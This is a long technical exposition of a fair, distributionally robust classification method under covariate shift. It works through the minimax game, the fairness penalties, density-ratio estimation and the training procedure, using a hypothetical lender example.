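Rezaei and colleagues prove that the method finds the fair predictor with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. Here, the divergence is the predictor's average log loss minus that of the true probabilities. For example, predicting 0.5 for people who repay with probability 0.8 adds 0.193 to their average log loss.

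The theorem requires the population distribution itself, not a sample, and fully expressive features, meaning that only the true probabilities satisfy the adversary's feature-matching constraints. Under these conditions, the predictor minimizes log loss against the truth among fair classifiers, which amounts to minimizing the divergence. A lender with a few thousand records and a dozen simple features meets neither condition.

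For fairness rules that depend on the true label, a second theorem states that the prediction step returns the closest fair distribution, averaged over the label. The theorem does not prove that this average is fair, and the example with the floor shows how it can be unfair.

### Experiments without a shift

The experiments used three standard datasets. Adult has 45,222 census records and is used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, with gender as the group. COMPAS has records of 6,167 criminal defendants and is used to predict reoffending, with white and non-white defendants as the groups. The Law School data cover 20,649 white and Black students and are used to predict who passes the bar exam. The results are averages over 20 random splits of each dataset into 70 percent training and 30 percent test records, so both sets came from the same population.

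Most of the baselines built on logistic regression. They included plain logistic regression, a method by Agarwal and colleagues that reduces fair classification to a series of problems in which some errors count more than others, and a method by Zafar and colleagues that limits the covariance between group and decision. For demographic parity, the comparison also included a method that reweights the training data, and for equalized odds, it included the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

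Under demographic parity, the truncated classifier had both the lowest average error and the smallest violation on Adult. On COMPAS, it gained the most fairness for the error it added. No method was clearly best on the Law School data, where the error axis of the published chart spans only half a percentage point. Under equalized odds, the classifier again had the best trade-off between error and fairness on Adult and COMPAS, and was competitive on Law School. Post-processing was about as fair or fairer, but made significantly more errors. Training and testing the truncated classifier on one split of Adult took about 5 seconds, compared with 80 for the covariance method and 100 for the reduction method.

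These results belong to 2019, and later comparisons are less favourable. *Superhuman Fairness* (2023), from the same research group, used the truncated classifier as a baseline, again without a shift. It trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half:

| Rule and method | Adult: error | Adult: violation | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, truncated classifier | 0.281 | 0.004 | 0.468 | 0.000 |
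| Demographic parity, post-processing | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.346 | 0.010 |
| Equalized odds, truncated classifier | 0.254 | 0.030 | 0.451 | 0.029 |
| Equalized odds, post-processing | 0.214 | 0.007 | 0.363 | 0.060 |

In the 2019 charts for equalized odds, the error axes end near 0.21 for Adult and 0.39 for COMPAS. The later paper doesn't explain the increase. Random decisions may contribute to it, since approving people with probability p causes more errors than always choosing the more likely label.

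Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that researchers making such comparisons usually require post-processing to equalize error rates exactly but let rival methods fall short, and that the methods often start from models of different quality. They trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data and compared methods at equal levels of fairness violation. Post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method tested, including the reduction by Agarwal and colleagues. They did not test the truncated classifier.

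The two papers' arguments are compatible. Rezaei and colleagues argue that post-processing can only reshape the scores of a finished model, while joint training can also change which applicants score highly. That matters when the finished model is a plain logistic regression that fits the data badly. Cruz and Hardt suggest that on tabular data, strong models such as gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) come close to the true probabilities, leaving little for joint training to improve.

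### Why missing labels break the construction

The fair set that the predictor must stay inside depends on a list of who repaid. For next year's applicants no such list exists, and the adversary's labels have to stand in for it. Group 0's true positive rate then becomes

E_trg[q p | group 0] / E_trg[q | group 0],

which multiplies one player's choice by the other's and divides by a quantity that the adversary also controls. Fairness is no longer a linear equation in p with known weights. (Demographic parity is the exception, because it needs no labels.)

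Take the lender who approves only the 20 people with steady incomes among group 0's 100 target applicants. The three admissible label distributions compared earlier give this group very different true positive rates:

| Repayment probability, steady | Repayment probability, irregular | True positive rate of group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 16/48 = 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12/60 = 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4/84 = 0.05 |

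The lender's decisions are the same in every row. The lender cannot restrict the predictor to fair classifiers before the game starts, because the adversary's choice of labels determines which classifiers are fair.

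## Adding fairness when the target labels are unknown

In the 2021 game of Rezaei and colleagues, the predictor can choose any probabilities, and fairness is part of the objective. The objective is the predictor's log loss on the target plus a penalty for the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The adversary's labels determine both terms.

### The objective

The predictor minimizes, and the adversary maximizes,

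J(p, q) = E_trg[−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + μ D(p, q),

where μ is the penalty weight and D is the fairness gap,

D(p, q) = E_trg[q p I₁] / g₁ − E_trg[q p I₀] / g₀.

I₁ equals 1 for people in group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and I₀ is defined the same way for group 0. g₁ is the share of the whole target population that belongs to group 1 and is truly positive, and g₀ is the corresponding share for group 0. The product qp is the probability that an applicant would repay and gets the loan.

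In the lender's target population of 200, g₁ is 60/200 = 0.3 and g₀ is 48/200 = 0.24. The lender approves 40 and 16 repayers in the two groups, which are 0.2 and 0.08 of the population, so the gap is 0.2/0.3 − 0.08/0.24 = 1/3, as before.

Both D and μ can be positive or negative. A positive μ penalizes the predictor when group 1 has the higher true positive rate and rewards it when group 0 does. A weight that is too large therefore creates a gap in the other direction. The lender wants D to be zero, so the training algorithm has to search for the weight that achieves this. The adversary's objective is the opposite of the predictor's, so a positive μ pushes it toward labels that make group 1's true positive rate look high and group 0's look low.

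### The group-rate constraint

The adversary still has to satisfy feature matching on the source data. Rezaei and colleagues add a second requirement, the group-rate constraint, which applies to the target:

E_trg[q I₁] = g₁ and E_trg[q I₀] = g₀.

Without it, the denominators in D would be E_trg[q I₁] and E_trg[q I₀], and the adversary could change them. The lender who approves only steady incomes had a true positive rate of 16/48 in group 0 when the repayment probabilities were 0.8 and 0.4, and of 4/84 when they were 0.2 and 1. At the midpoint, where the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the rate is 10/66, or 0.15, while the average of the two rates is 0.19, so the rate is not linear in the labels.

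Suppose the number of repayers in group 0 is fixed at 48, and feature matching is set aside. The adversary may choose labels of 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.5, because both pairs give 48 repayers. The true positive rates are 16/48 and 8/48. Halfway between the two pairs, at 0.6 and 0.45, the rate is 12/48, which is the average of the two rates. This happens because the true positive rate is a weighted sum of the adversary's labels when the denominator is fixed.

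With g fixed, the objective is convex for the predictor, because for fixed labels the log loss is convex in p and the gap is linear in p. For fixed predictions, the objective and the constraints are linear in q. The two players can therefore move in either order without changing the value of the game. Grünwald and Dawid proved results of this kind for general losses under regularity conditions. The penalized loss is a loss in this sense because it depends only on a person's label and the probability that person receives. If g could vary, the penalty for approving one person who repays would also depend on everyone else's labels.

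The constraint also limits how the adversary can change the gap. Because the number of positive labels in group 0 is fixed, the adversary can move them around within the group but can no longer lower the group's true positive rate by adding repayers whom the lender rejects. Suppose the predictor gives 0.8 to applicants with steady incomes and 0.4 to those with irregular ones. With the true labels, group 0's true positive rate is (16 × 0.8 + 32 × 0.4)/48 = 0.53. If the adversary moves eight of the positive labels from applicants with steady incomes to those with irregular ones, the rate falls to 0.47.

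In the lender's example, the constraint even narrows group 0's two repayment probabilities to a single pair. Matching the overall source share requires them to add up to 1.2, and also requiring 48 repayers in the target leaves only the true pair. But the lender has to estimate the number of repayers, and an estimate of 56 would instead leave about 0.67 and 0.53, ruling out the true pair.

Fixing the shares is a common technique. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021) fix the shares of all four combinations of group and label, with an adversary that can move the training records themselves by a limited distance. This makes the conditional rates linear for the same reason as here. They can take the shares from their training data because they assume the classifier will be used on the same population. Under covariate shift, the lender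 needs the target's shares but has no target labels to compute them from.

### The equilibrium for one applicant

To solve the game, attach a multiplier θ to feature matching and multipliers λ₁ and λ₀ to the two group-rate constraints. The problem then splits into a separate small game for each kind of applicant. Let

s = r(x, a) θ·φ(x, a) + λ_a,

which is the score multiplied by the density ratio, plus the multiplier for the applicant's group. The group multiplier has no factor of r because the group-rate constraint averages over the target. Let

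c = μ/g₁ for group 1, and c = −μ/g₀ for group 0.

(The letter c stood for the source averages in the game without fairness. From here on it is the charge for approving a repayer.)

If the adversary gives this applicant a positive label, the predictor pays −log p + cp, and the adversary also collects s through its constraints. If the label is negative, the amount is −log(1 − p), with no charge, because rejecting or approving a defaulter does not affect a true positive rate. The adversary prefers the label with the larger amount. It chooses a q strictly between 0 and 1 only when the two are equal:

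−log p + cp + s = −log(1 − p),

or, rearranged,

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + cp.

Without the last term, this would be logistic regression with the ratio-weighted score. That term puts p on both sides of the equation, and no simple formula gives p directly.

The adversary's q follows from the predictor's side. Given q, the predictor minimizes

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + cqp.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

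−q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p) + cq = 0.

Multiplying by p(1 − p) turns this into p − q + cqp(1 − p) = 0, so

q = p / (1 − cp(1 − p)).

When μ is zero, c is zero, and both players choose the same probability, as in Liu and Ziebart's game. When c is positive, the denominator is below 1 and q is larger than p. When c is negative, q is smaller than p. (The preprint by Rezaei and colleagues misprints this formula, with c where cp should stand in the denominator. The published version has it right.)

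### The cap on p

The formula for q can give a value above 1, which no probability can have. The condition q ≤ 1 means p ≤ 1 − cp(1 − p), which factors into

(1 − p)(1 − cp) ≥ 0.

For p below 1, this requires p ≤ 1/c. The condition always holds when c is at most 1, and otherwise it caps every prediction in the group at 1/c.

The cap results from the trade-off between log loss and the fairness penalty. Suppose c is 2 and the adversary assigns probability 1 to an applicant repaying. If the predictor also assigns probability 1, its log loss is 0 and its fairness penalty is 2. If it assigns 0.5, its log loss is 0.69 and its penalty is 1, for a total of 1.69, which is the minimum over all values of p. The predictor therefore never goes above 0.5 in this group, even for an applicant who is certain to repay.

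There is at most one solution below the cap. The derivative of log(p/(1 − p)) − cp with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)) − c, which is positive for p ≤ 1/c because 1/p is at least c and dividing by 1 − p makes it larger. The expression therefore increases from minus infinity and reaches s at most once before p gets to 1/c. If it doesn't reach s, the adversary prefers a positive label even at the cap, and the equilibrium is p = 1/c and q = 1. This happens when s is greater than −1 − log(c − 1). For c = 2 the threshold is −1.

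Rezaei and colleagues find p by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the solution. They justify this by monotonicity, which holds over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if c is at most 4. Above that, a search has to stay below the cap. With c = 6 and s = −3, the equation has three solutions:

| Solution p | Implied q | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.12 | yes |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | no |
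| 0.93 | 1.53 | no |

The cap is 1/6, and only 0.07 is below it. Values of c this large can occur in practice. In their experiments, Rezaei and colleagues searched for μ between −1.5 and 1.5, and μ = 1.5 with g₁ = 0.25 gives c = 6. The cap takes effect at a smaller μ when the group is small, because c is μ divided by the group's share. If truly positive members of group 1 make up 5% of the target, μ = 0.25 gives c = 5 and a cap of 0.2.

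A negative c needs no limit, since q then stays between 0 and 1 for every p. The 2020 classifier had a floor under one group and a cap on the other. Here the floor disappears because the fairness term weights each applicant by q. Approving an applicant whom the adversary labels as certain to default does not raise group 0's true positive rate, so the predictor gains nothing by it.

The value c = 1 also matters in a related method. In *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) add a fairness penalty to logistic regression and minimize the total under a worst-case distribution near the training data, again with fixed shares for each group and label. Their predictor can choose only the weights of a logistic regression, and the gap in average probabilities isn't convex in those weights, so they compare the groups' average log-probabilities.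 Their theorem requires a penalty weight no larger than the smaller of the two groups' shares of positives, which means |c| ≤ 1 in the notation used here. Beyond that point, the term for a repayer in the penalized group changes sign and stops being convex. The 2021 game stays convex for any μ because the predictor chooses each p separately and the charge is linear in p, though a large weight does produce a cap.

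### A case with two equal groups

Suppose half of the target applicants belong to each group, and a predictor trained without fairness gives each applicant 0.5. Then s is 0 for everybody, and each group's share of true positives is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Setting μ to 0.25 gives c = 1 in group 1 and c = −1 in group 0.

In group 1, p must satisfy log(p/(1 − p)) = p, which gives p = 0.659 and q = 0.659/(1 − 0.659 × 0.341) = 0.85. In group 0, the equation is log(p/(1 − p)) = −p, which gives p = 0.401 and q = 0.401/(1 + 0.401 × 0.599) = 0.32.

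Group 1's probability rose from 0.5 to 0.66 and group 0's fell, even though a positive μ penalizes the predictor for approving repayers in group 1. This happens because the adversary chooses labels to maximize the predictor's loss. If the predictor kept p at 0.5 in group 1, its loss would be 0.693 + 0.5 = 1.193 on a positive label and only 0.693 on a negative one, so the adversary would label everyone positive. Raising p lowers the loss on positive labels and increases it on negative ones, until both equal 1.076 at p = 0.659.

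But these numbers hold s at zero, and the adversary's labels now violate its constraints. With q at 0.85, truly positive members of group 1 would make up 0.425 of the target instead of 0.25. Group 0's share would be 0.16. Training has to refit θ and the group multipliers until the adversary's labels meet the required averages again. In this case all applicants within a group are alike, so q has to return to 0.5 in both groups, and the group multipliers can do this alone:

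| | s | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, before refitting | 0 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Group 0, before refitting | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Group 1, after refitting | −0.86 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Group 0, after refitting | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

After refitting, group 1's probability is below 0.5 and group 0's is above it, as expected from the penalty. This direction was already visible in the gap between p and q, since p is lower than q in group 1 and higher in group 0, both before and after refitting. Because the constraints fix the averages of q, a predictor that stays below q in group 1 must approve fewer of that group's repayers.

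The predictor's log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.722, and the gap falls from 0 to −0.24. Multiplied by μ, the gap lowers the predictor's objective by 0.059, about twice the increase in log loss. No lender would want this result, because the gap was zero to begin with. A penalty of this size makes sense only when group 1 starts with the higher rate.

The case also covers applicants unlike anyone in the source. For them, r is zero and s reduces to the group multiplier λ. The fairness-blind predictor gives them all a probability of 0.5, but once μ is nonzero, their probability depends only on their group. If the whole target lay outside the source, everyone in group 1 would get 0.38 and everyone in group 0 would get 0.62, as in the last two rows of the table.

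### The lender's gap, closed

The lender example has a gap in true positive rates between the groups that a fairness penalty could reduce. If feature matching includes the steady-income feature separately for each group, the adversary can choose only the true repayment probabilities, 0.8 and 0.4. The group shares are then exactly 0.3 and 0.24. Without the penalty, the predictor also gives 0.8 and 0.4. If the lender approves each applicant at random with that probability, the true positive rate is (40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4)/60 = 0.67 in group 1 and 0.53 in group 0.

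With q known, the predictor's condition is a quadratic equation in p. A weight of 0.153 closes the gap, with c = 0.51 in group 1 and −0.64 in group 0:

| Applicants | Number in target | q | p without penalty | p with μ = 0.153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, steady | 50 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Group 1, irregular | 50 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Group 0, steady | 20 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Group 0, irregular | 80 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

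Both true positive rates are now 0.60. Adding fairness raises the average log loss only slightly, from 0.613 to 0.623.

As with the 2020 classifier, this equality depends on random approvals. If the lender instead used a cut-off of 0.5, it would still approve exactly the people with steady incomes, and the gap would stay at one third.

The correction also requires the lender to treat applicants with the same finances differently. An applicant with a steady income gets a probability of 0.86 in group 0 and 0.72 in group 1, although both repay with probability 0.8. The lender must therefore know and use each applicant's group to make decisions. Taskesen and colleagues point out that using attributes such as race or gender in decisions is often illegal. Their classifier, like that of Wang and colleagues, uses the group in training but not afterwards. The 2021 method doesn't have that restriction,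 so a lender who may not use the group in decisions could not apply these probabilities.

### Extending the game to equalized odds

For equalized odds, the objective needs a second penalty, with weight ν, for the gap in false positive rates. Let h₁ be the share of the target that is in group 1 and truly negative, and define h₀ likewise for group 0. Let b be ν/h₁ in group 1 and −ν/h₀ in group 0. The penalties then add cp to the predictor's loss for an applicant with a positive label and bp for one with a negative label.

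Rezaei and colleagues add a matching group-rate constraint for the negatives. With two labels, this doesn't restrict the adversary any further if the estimates are consistent. We know from the unlabelled data how many target applicants belong to each group, so fixing the number of repayers also fixes the number of defaulters. In the lender's example, group 1 is half of the target and g₁ is 0.3, so h₁ must be 0.2.

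The same two steps as before give the equilibrium. Making the adversary indifferent between the labels gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + (c − b)p,

and the predictor's best reply gives

q = p(1 + b(1 − p)) / (1 − (c − b)p(1 − p)).

The supplement to the preprint by Rezaei and colleagues derives the general conditions for both penalties, but its simplified equation for two labels keeps only the terms for a positive label. This is correct for equalized opportunity, where b is zero, but for equalized odds the equation omits the −bp term, so code that uses it would compute the wrong p.

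The second penalty restores the floor on p. If b is below −1, q can only be zero or more when p is at least 1 − 1/|b|. With b = −2, even an applicant who is certain to default gets a probability of 0.5, because the predictor is rewarded for approving defaulters in a group whose false positive rate is too low. This follows from the definition of equalized odds, which a lender can satisfy by approving more defaulters in one group or fewer in the other.

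If b equals c, the penalty does not depend on the label. The term (c − b)p vanishes, p is the ordinary logistic value, and q is p + cp(1 − p). Demographic parity produces this same relation between the players. For demographic parity, which needs no labels, Rezaei and colleagues drop the group-rate constraint, and the game reduces to the 2020 classifier with its fairness equation averaged over the target.

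## Training the classifier and the quantities it must estimate

The equilibrium formulas give p and q for an applicant only if the lender already knows the density ratio r, the group shares g₁ and g₀, the multipliers θ and λ, and the penalty weight μ. Rezaei and colleagues obtain them in this order:

1. Estimate r for every source and target record.
2. Fit the robust classifier without fairness (μ = 0) and average its probabilities over the target to get g₁ and g₀.
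3. Fix a value of μ and train θ and λ in many small steps, solving for p and q again at each step.
4. Measure the gap in true positive rates using the adversary's labels. If it isn't zero, choose another μ and go back to step 3.

### Density ratios from two principal components

Liu and Ziebart treated density estimation as a separate problem for others to solve. The 2021 method requires density estimates, so Rezaei and colleagues estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. A few hundred records are far too few to estimate a density over 20 features, so they first reduce each record to two numbers, its first two principal components. They then use kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every record (here with a standard deviation of 0.3) and averages the bumps. To avoid extreme ratios, they add a constant to every density, 0.01 for most datasets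 and 0.001 for the smallest, and rescale the results to sum to 1 over the records.

The rescaling is harmless if it multiplies every ratio by the same number, because θ can shrink by that factor and leave the predictions unchanged (apart from the effect of regularization). The added constant matters more. For a target applicant who resembles nobody else in either sample, r is near zero in theory and the classifier should give 0.5. With 400 target records, the applicant's own bump contributes a target density of 0.0044, so the estimated ratio before rescaling is 0.01/0.0144 = 0.69, and a score of 2 gives a probability of 0.80. In the middle of a large cluster of such applicants, the ratio would drop to about 0.06 and the prediction would again be close to 0.5. The smoothing therefore removes the classifier's caution for isolated applicants, about whom the source data contain the least information.

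Reducing the data to two components is safer in these experiments than it would be for a lender, because Rezaei and colleagues created the shift by sampling along the first principal component. The true ratio therefore depends on that component alone. A real shift can occur in any feature, including one that contributes little to the leading components.

Even so, they report that on the Drug data, where the task is to classify drug users, both their results and those of the robust classifier without fairness were highly sensitive to the accuracy of the ratios when the shift was mild. Under a mild shift the true ratios are close to 1, so much of the variation in the estimates is probably noise. Using two components worked much better than one, which is odd given how they drew the samples. The second component may have picked up chance differences between the samples.

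A lender can't detect a wrong ratio by checking whether training succeeded. Training adjusts θ until the adversary's labels match the source averages, and it can do this with almost any ratios. In the lender's example with only the overall share matched, group 0 has 50 steady and 50 irregular incomes in the source. Three beliefs about the target give these results:

| Believed target split, steady to irregular | r | Fitted probabilities | Share of repayers in source | Predicted repayers in target |
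|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 80 (true) | 2.5 and 0.625 | 0.66 and 0.54 | 0.60 | 56 |
| 50 to 50 | 1 and 1 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 10 to 90 | 5 and 0.56 | 0.68 and 0.52 | 0.60 | 55 |

(The last column applies the fitted probabilities to the true split.) All three fits satisfy the constraint exactly.

The harm from an error in the estimated ratio depends on the true ratio. Suppose the estimate is twice the true ratio and the score is 2. If the true ratio is 0.01, the predicted probability moves from 0.505 to 0.510, while an importance weight would fall from 100 to 50. If the true ratio is 0.5, the probability moves from 0.73 to 0.88. If it is 3, the probability hardly changes, but the log loss on an applicant who defaults doubles from 6 to 12. The game is therefore least sensitive to errors where the true ratio is small, which is where importance weighting is most sensitive.

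### Density ratios from a classifier

A common alternative avoids densities altogether. The lender pools the two samples, labels each record as source or target, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With samples of equal size,

r(x) = P(source | x) / P(target | x).

Among people with steady incomes in group 0, the pooled data contain 50 source and 20 target records. A record from these people therefore has a probability of 5/7 of being from the source and 2/7 of being from the target, and the ratio r is 2.5. In 2017, Liu and Ziebart used logistic regression to estimate such ratios, with regularization to keep them moderate.

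This method had little theory behind it until recently. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) prove error bounds for the simpler task of estimating the target average of an unknown bounded function from source records where its values are known. They weight each record by the estimated 1/r and drop records whose weight exceeds a limit. Their theorem for logistic regression assumes that both populations belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussians, so that log r is linear in known features. A version for kernels assumes that log r lies in the kernel's function space. Both also require that the populations are not too far apart.

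The number of records that suffices grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many records. For Gaussians with known covariance, the number grows as about 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many.

The game needs r instead of 1/r. For the estimate itself this makes no difference, since the same classifier gives both. The guarantee does not carry over as it stands, because it concerns a weighted average, while the game puts r inside a logistic function. Part of the reasoning does carry over. Let r̂ be the ratio of two estimated densities, let V_src and V_trg be the areas between the estimated and true density curves, and suppose r̂ never exceeds B. Then

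E_trg|r̂ − r| = ∫ |r̂ P_trg − P_src| ≤ V_src + B · V_trg.

The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4. So without the fairness penalty, and for a fixed θ whose scores stay between −S and S, the average error in the probabilities is at most S/4 times this bound. With both areas at 0.02 and B at 10, the bound is 0.22, so if scores stay between −2 and 2, the average error is at most 0.11. With scores of 24, which the earlier example with twenty features required, the limit is above 1, so it is useless.

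The inequality also shows that accuracy matters more for the density in the denominator. In Adil and Błasiok's weight, that is the source density. In the game it is the target density, and a lender may have plenty of unlabelled records from which to estimate it.

### Ratios without an upper limit

Most theory on density ratios assumes that they are bounded, which is false even for two Gaussians with different means. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop this assumption. They take the ratio of the target density to a mixture of the source and target densities, instead of to the source density alone. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio cannot exceed 2. They estimate it with a kernel method, cut off the largest values, and convert the result back to the ordinary weight 1/r.

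The theorem assumes that the relative ratio is smooth enough for the kernel to represent it, and that the weights have a finite m-th moment (the average of their m-th power over the source) for some m above 2. With n unlabelled records from each population, the error bound shrinks as n^(−a(1 − 4/m)), where a is 1/4 for the least smooth ratios allowed and approaches 1/2 for very smooth ones. The bound therefore shrinks only if m exceeds 4. With m = 8 and a = 1/4, halving it takes 256 times as many records.

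Inverting the estimated weight to get r would be risky. If the true weight is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.05, the weight is off by only 0.05, but r goes from 10 to 20. Swapping the two populations before applying the theorem avoids this problem, because the theorem then bounds the error in r itself, averaged over the target, as the game requires. The moment condition now applies to r over the target, so it fails if the source contains many people of a kind almost absent from the target. The paper's further result, on regression with estimated weights, does not apply here because it concerns squared loss and importance weighting.

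When the populations are very far apart, a classifier separates them almost perfectly, and its probabilities are of little use for estimating r. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions telescoping for such pairs, which estimates the ratios between neighbours in a chain of intermediate distributions and multiplies them. Neither telescoping nor the two theorems addresses how the fairness gap changes when training refits θ to imperfect ratios.

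### Group shares from a cautious model

Rezaei and colleagues use the ratios to fit Liu and Ziebart's classifier, then average its probabilities over the target separately for each group. These averages are g₁ and g₀, which they treat as known for the rest of training.

The estimate is circular because the game needs the group shares to constrain the adversary, but the shares come from the same adversary's labels in the game without fairness. Those labels are close to 0.5 wherever source data are scarce, so each estimated share moves toward half of the group's size. In the table above, the estimate for group 0 is 56 repayers even with the true ratios, while the actual number is 48. The error can be far larger for a group that the source hardly covers. If 5% of such a group's members are positive, the estimate can be up to ten times the true share. A wrong share changes both the charge c for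 approving a repayer and the number of positive labels that the adversary must assign.

At μ = 0 the group-rate constraint therefore has no effect, because the adversary's optimal labels already satisfy it. The constraint starts to matter when the fairness penalty shifts the adversary's optimum away from those labels.

The lender could instead estimate the shares by importance weighting, which gives the correct 48 in this example but is unreliable under large shifts. The circular estimate, however, guarantees that at least one label distribution satisfies all the constraints. If feature matching fixes the repayment probabilities at 0.8 and 0.4 but a separate estimate puts the number of repayers at 50, no label distribution satisfies both, and without regularization the multipliers would grow indefinitely.

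### The training steps

For a fixed μ, each step begins by solving for p at every source and target record by binary search. The search runs from 0 to 1, or to 1/c if c is above 1, and about twenty halvings locate p to within one millionth. The equilibrium formula then gives q. With η for the learning rate, a small number that decreases over time, the updates are

θ ← θ + η (E_src[y φ] − E_src[q φ] − C ∇‖θ‖)

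λ_a ← λ_a + η (g_a − E_trg[q I_a]).

If the adversary's labels give too low an average for some feature, the θ update raises that feature's weight, which raises q for the people who have the feature. The λ update corrects each group's share of positives in the same way. Only the θ update needs labels. It uses only source records, while the λ update uses the whole target sample. The ratios affect both updates only through the score. For fixed μ, the problem is convex in θ and λ, so suitably decreasing steps lead to the global optimum.

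The pseudocode in the 2021 paper sets θ and λ to η times the bracket instead of adding that amount to their previous values. In the earlier case with two equal groups and μ = 0.25, truly positive members of group 1 at first make up 42.5% of the target under the adversary's labels, instead of 25%. If the update is added to the previous value with a learning rate of 1, the first step moves λ₁ from 0 to −0.175, and further steps should take it to −0.86. Under the printed rule, λ₁ could never go below −0.25, because the bracket can't, and it would return to zero as η decreased. The omission is presumably a slip, since Liu and Ziebart's 2014 pseudocode keeps the previous value. The pseudocode in both papers also adds the penalty term where it should subtract it, which would push θ away from zero.

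### The search for μ

Rezaei and colleagues use binary search between −1.5 and 1.5 to look for the μ at which the gap D is zero. At each trial value, they retrain and then compute D from the predictor's probabilities and the adversary's labels on the target.

In the lender's example with known repayment probabilities, the gap is 0.13 at μ = 0, so the search moves up. It tries 0.75, 0.375 and 0.188, which are all too large, then 0.094 and 0.141, which are too small, and then 0.164, which is too large. After these seven trials, the search has narrowed the range to between 0.141 and 0.164, which contains the answer, 0.153.

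The range is wide. For two groups of equal size with identical applicants, half of them truly positive in each group, μ = 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, a gap of −0.72.

Binary search works only if the gap falls steadily as μ rises. Rezaei and colleagues assume this near the zero point, and call the assumption mild if the constraints restrict the adversary enough. That condition matters because the measured gap D is the slope of the game's value, V(μ). If the constraints left only one possible label distribution, V would be the minimum over p of functions that are straight lines in μ. Such a minimum can only bend downward, so the gap would never rise. When the adversary has a choice, V is the maximum of many such curves, which can bend upward, and the gap grows with μ wherever it does.

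The case with two equal groups shows both behaviours. If the adversary has no constraints, raising μ from 0 to 0.25 raises the gap term in the objective from 0 to 0.86. With the group-rate constraint, the same change lowers it to −0.24. Most applications lie between these extremes, with few matched features and many kinds of applicants, and the paper doesn't prove that the gap is monotone there. A lender can check whether it is by plotting the gap over a grid of μ values, which needs no labelled data, but the plot would show only the gap under the adversary's labels.

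### Regularization without target labels

The term C∇‖θ‖ loosens feature matching. If the penalty is C times the length of θ, as in the pseudocode, the adversary's vector of feature averages may be up to a distance C from the source's. The penalty does not apply to λ, so the group rates must still match exactly, and when the two requirements conflict, the feature averages match less closely.

If C is too small, the adversary has to reproduce sampling noise, which can rule out the true labels, and if C is too large, the features lose their influence. With twenty standardized features, the source averages are at most about 2.2 away from those of an adversary that assigns everyone a probability of 0.5, so θ would stay at zero in the game without fairness at C = 10, the largest value that Rezaei and colleagues tried.

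Memarrast describes choosing the regularization penalty for the unshifted classifier by log loss on held-out labelled records. Under a shift, no such records exist for the target. The 2021 paper picks the best regularization parameter C between 0.00001 and 10 as though source and target had the same distribution. This favors classifiers that do well on people like those in the source, but a classifier for the target may need a different amount of regularization.

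Liu and Ziebart recommended setting the penalty from the sampling error in the source averages, which also needs no target labels. For 400 records, the error in the average of a standardized feature times the label is typically at most 0.05, so for twenty features the total distance is at most about 0.22. Another option is importance-weighted cross-validation, which weights the losses on held-out source records by 1/r. But in the German data with the larger shifts, 400 records have an effective sample size of only about 25, which is very small for comparing seven values of C. Choosing the C with the lowest worst-case loss would not work either. Looser constraints give the adversary more freedom to raise the loss, so without fairness this rule would always select the smallest C.

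### What the classifier needs when it makes a decision

As the lender's example showed, the classifier needs each applicant's group because the group multiplier λ_a, the charge c and the ratio r all depend on it. A recording error can therefore change the decision. For example, a person from group 0 with a steady income would get 0.72 instead of 0.86 if the wrong group were on file.

The lender also needs a sample of the target population before training, because r, the group shares and λ all depend on it. If the mix of applicants changes again, the lender has to re-estimate all three and repeat the search for μ.

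## What the equilibrium guarantees about fairness

Training stops at a penalty weight μ for which the fairness gap D is zero under the equilibrium adversary's labels. A lender would want the gap to be zero for every admissible label distribution, or at least for the true labels, but the training guarantees neither. Rezaei and colleagues accurately describe their tuning as serving "to provide fairness against the adversary", and they prove no bound on the true gap. The bounds below are derived from their definition of the game and are not theorems in their paper.

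### A gap that remains under ideal conditions

In the lender's target population, group 1 has 50 people with steady incomes and 50 with irregular ones, while group 0 has 20 and 80. The true repayment probabilities are 0.8 for steady incomes and 0.4 for irregular ones. If the source has the same mix, r is 1 everywhere and there is no error from estimating it. The lender matches three averages: the share of people who repaid, the share who had a steady income and repaid, and the share who belonged to group 1 and repaid. These are first-order features, which Rezaei and colleagues used in their experiments. They fix how many people with steady incomes repay overall, but not how many repay in each group.

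Without a penalty, the predictor gives the true probabilities, so the group shares are exact too. The gap is then 0.13. Solving the game numerically, the weight at which the adversary's labels give a zero gap is 0.211:

| Applicants | Number | True probability | Adversary's q | Predictor's p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, steady | 50 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Group 1, irregular | 50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
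| Group 0, steady | 20 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Group 0, irregular | 80 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

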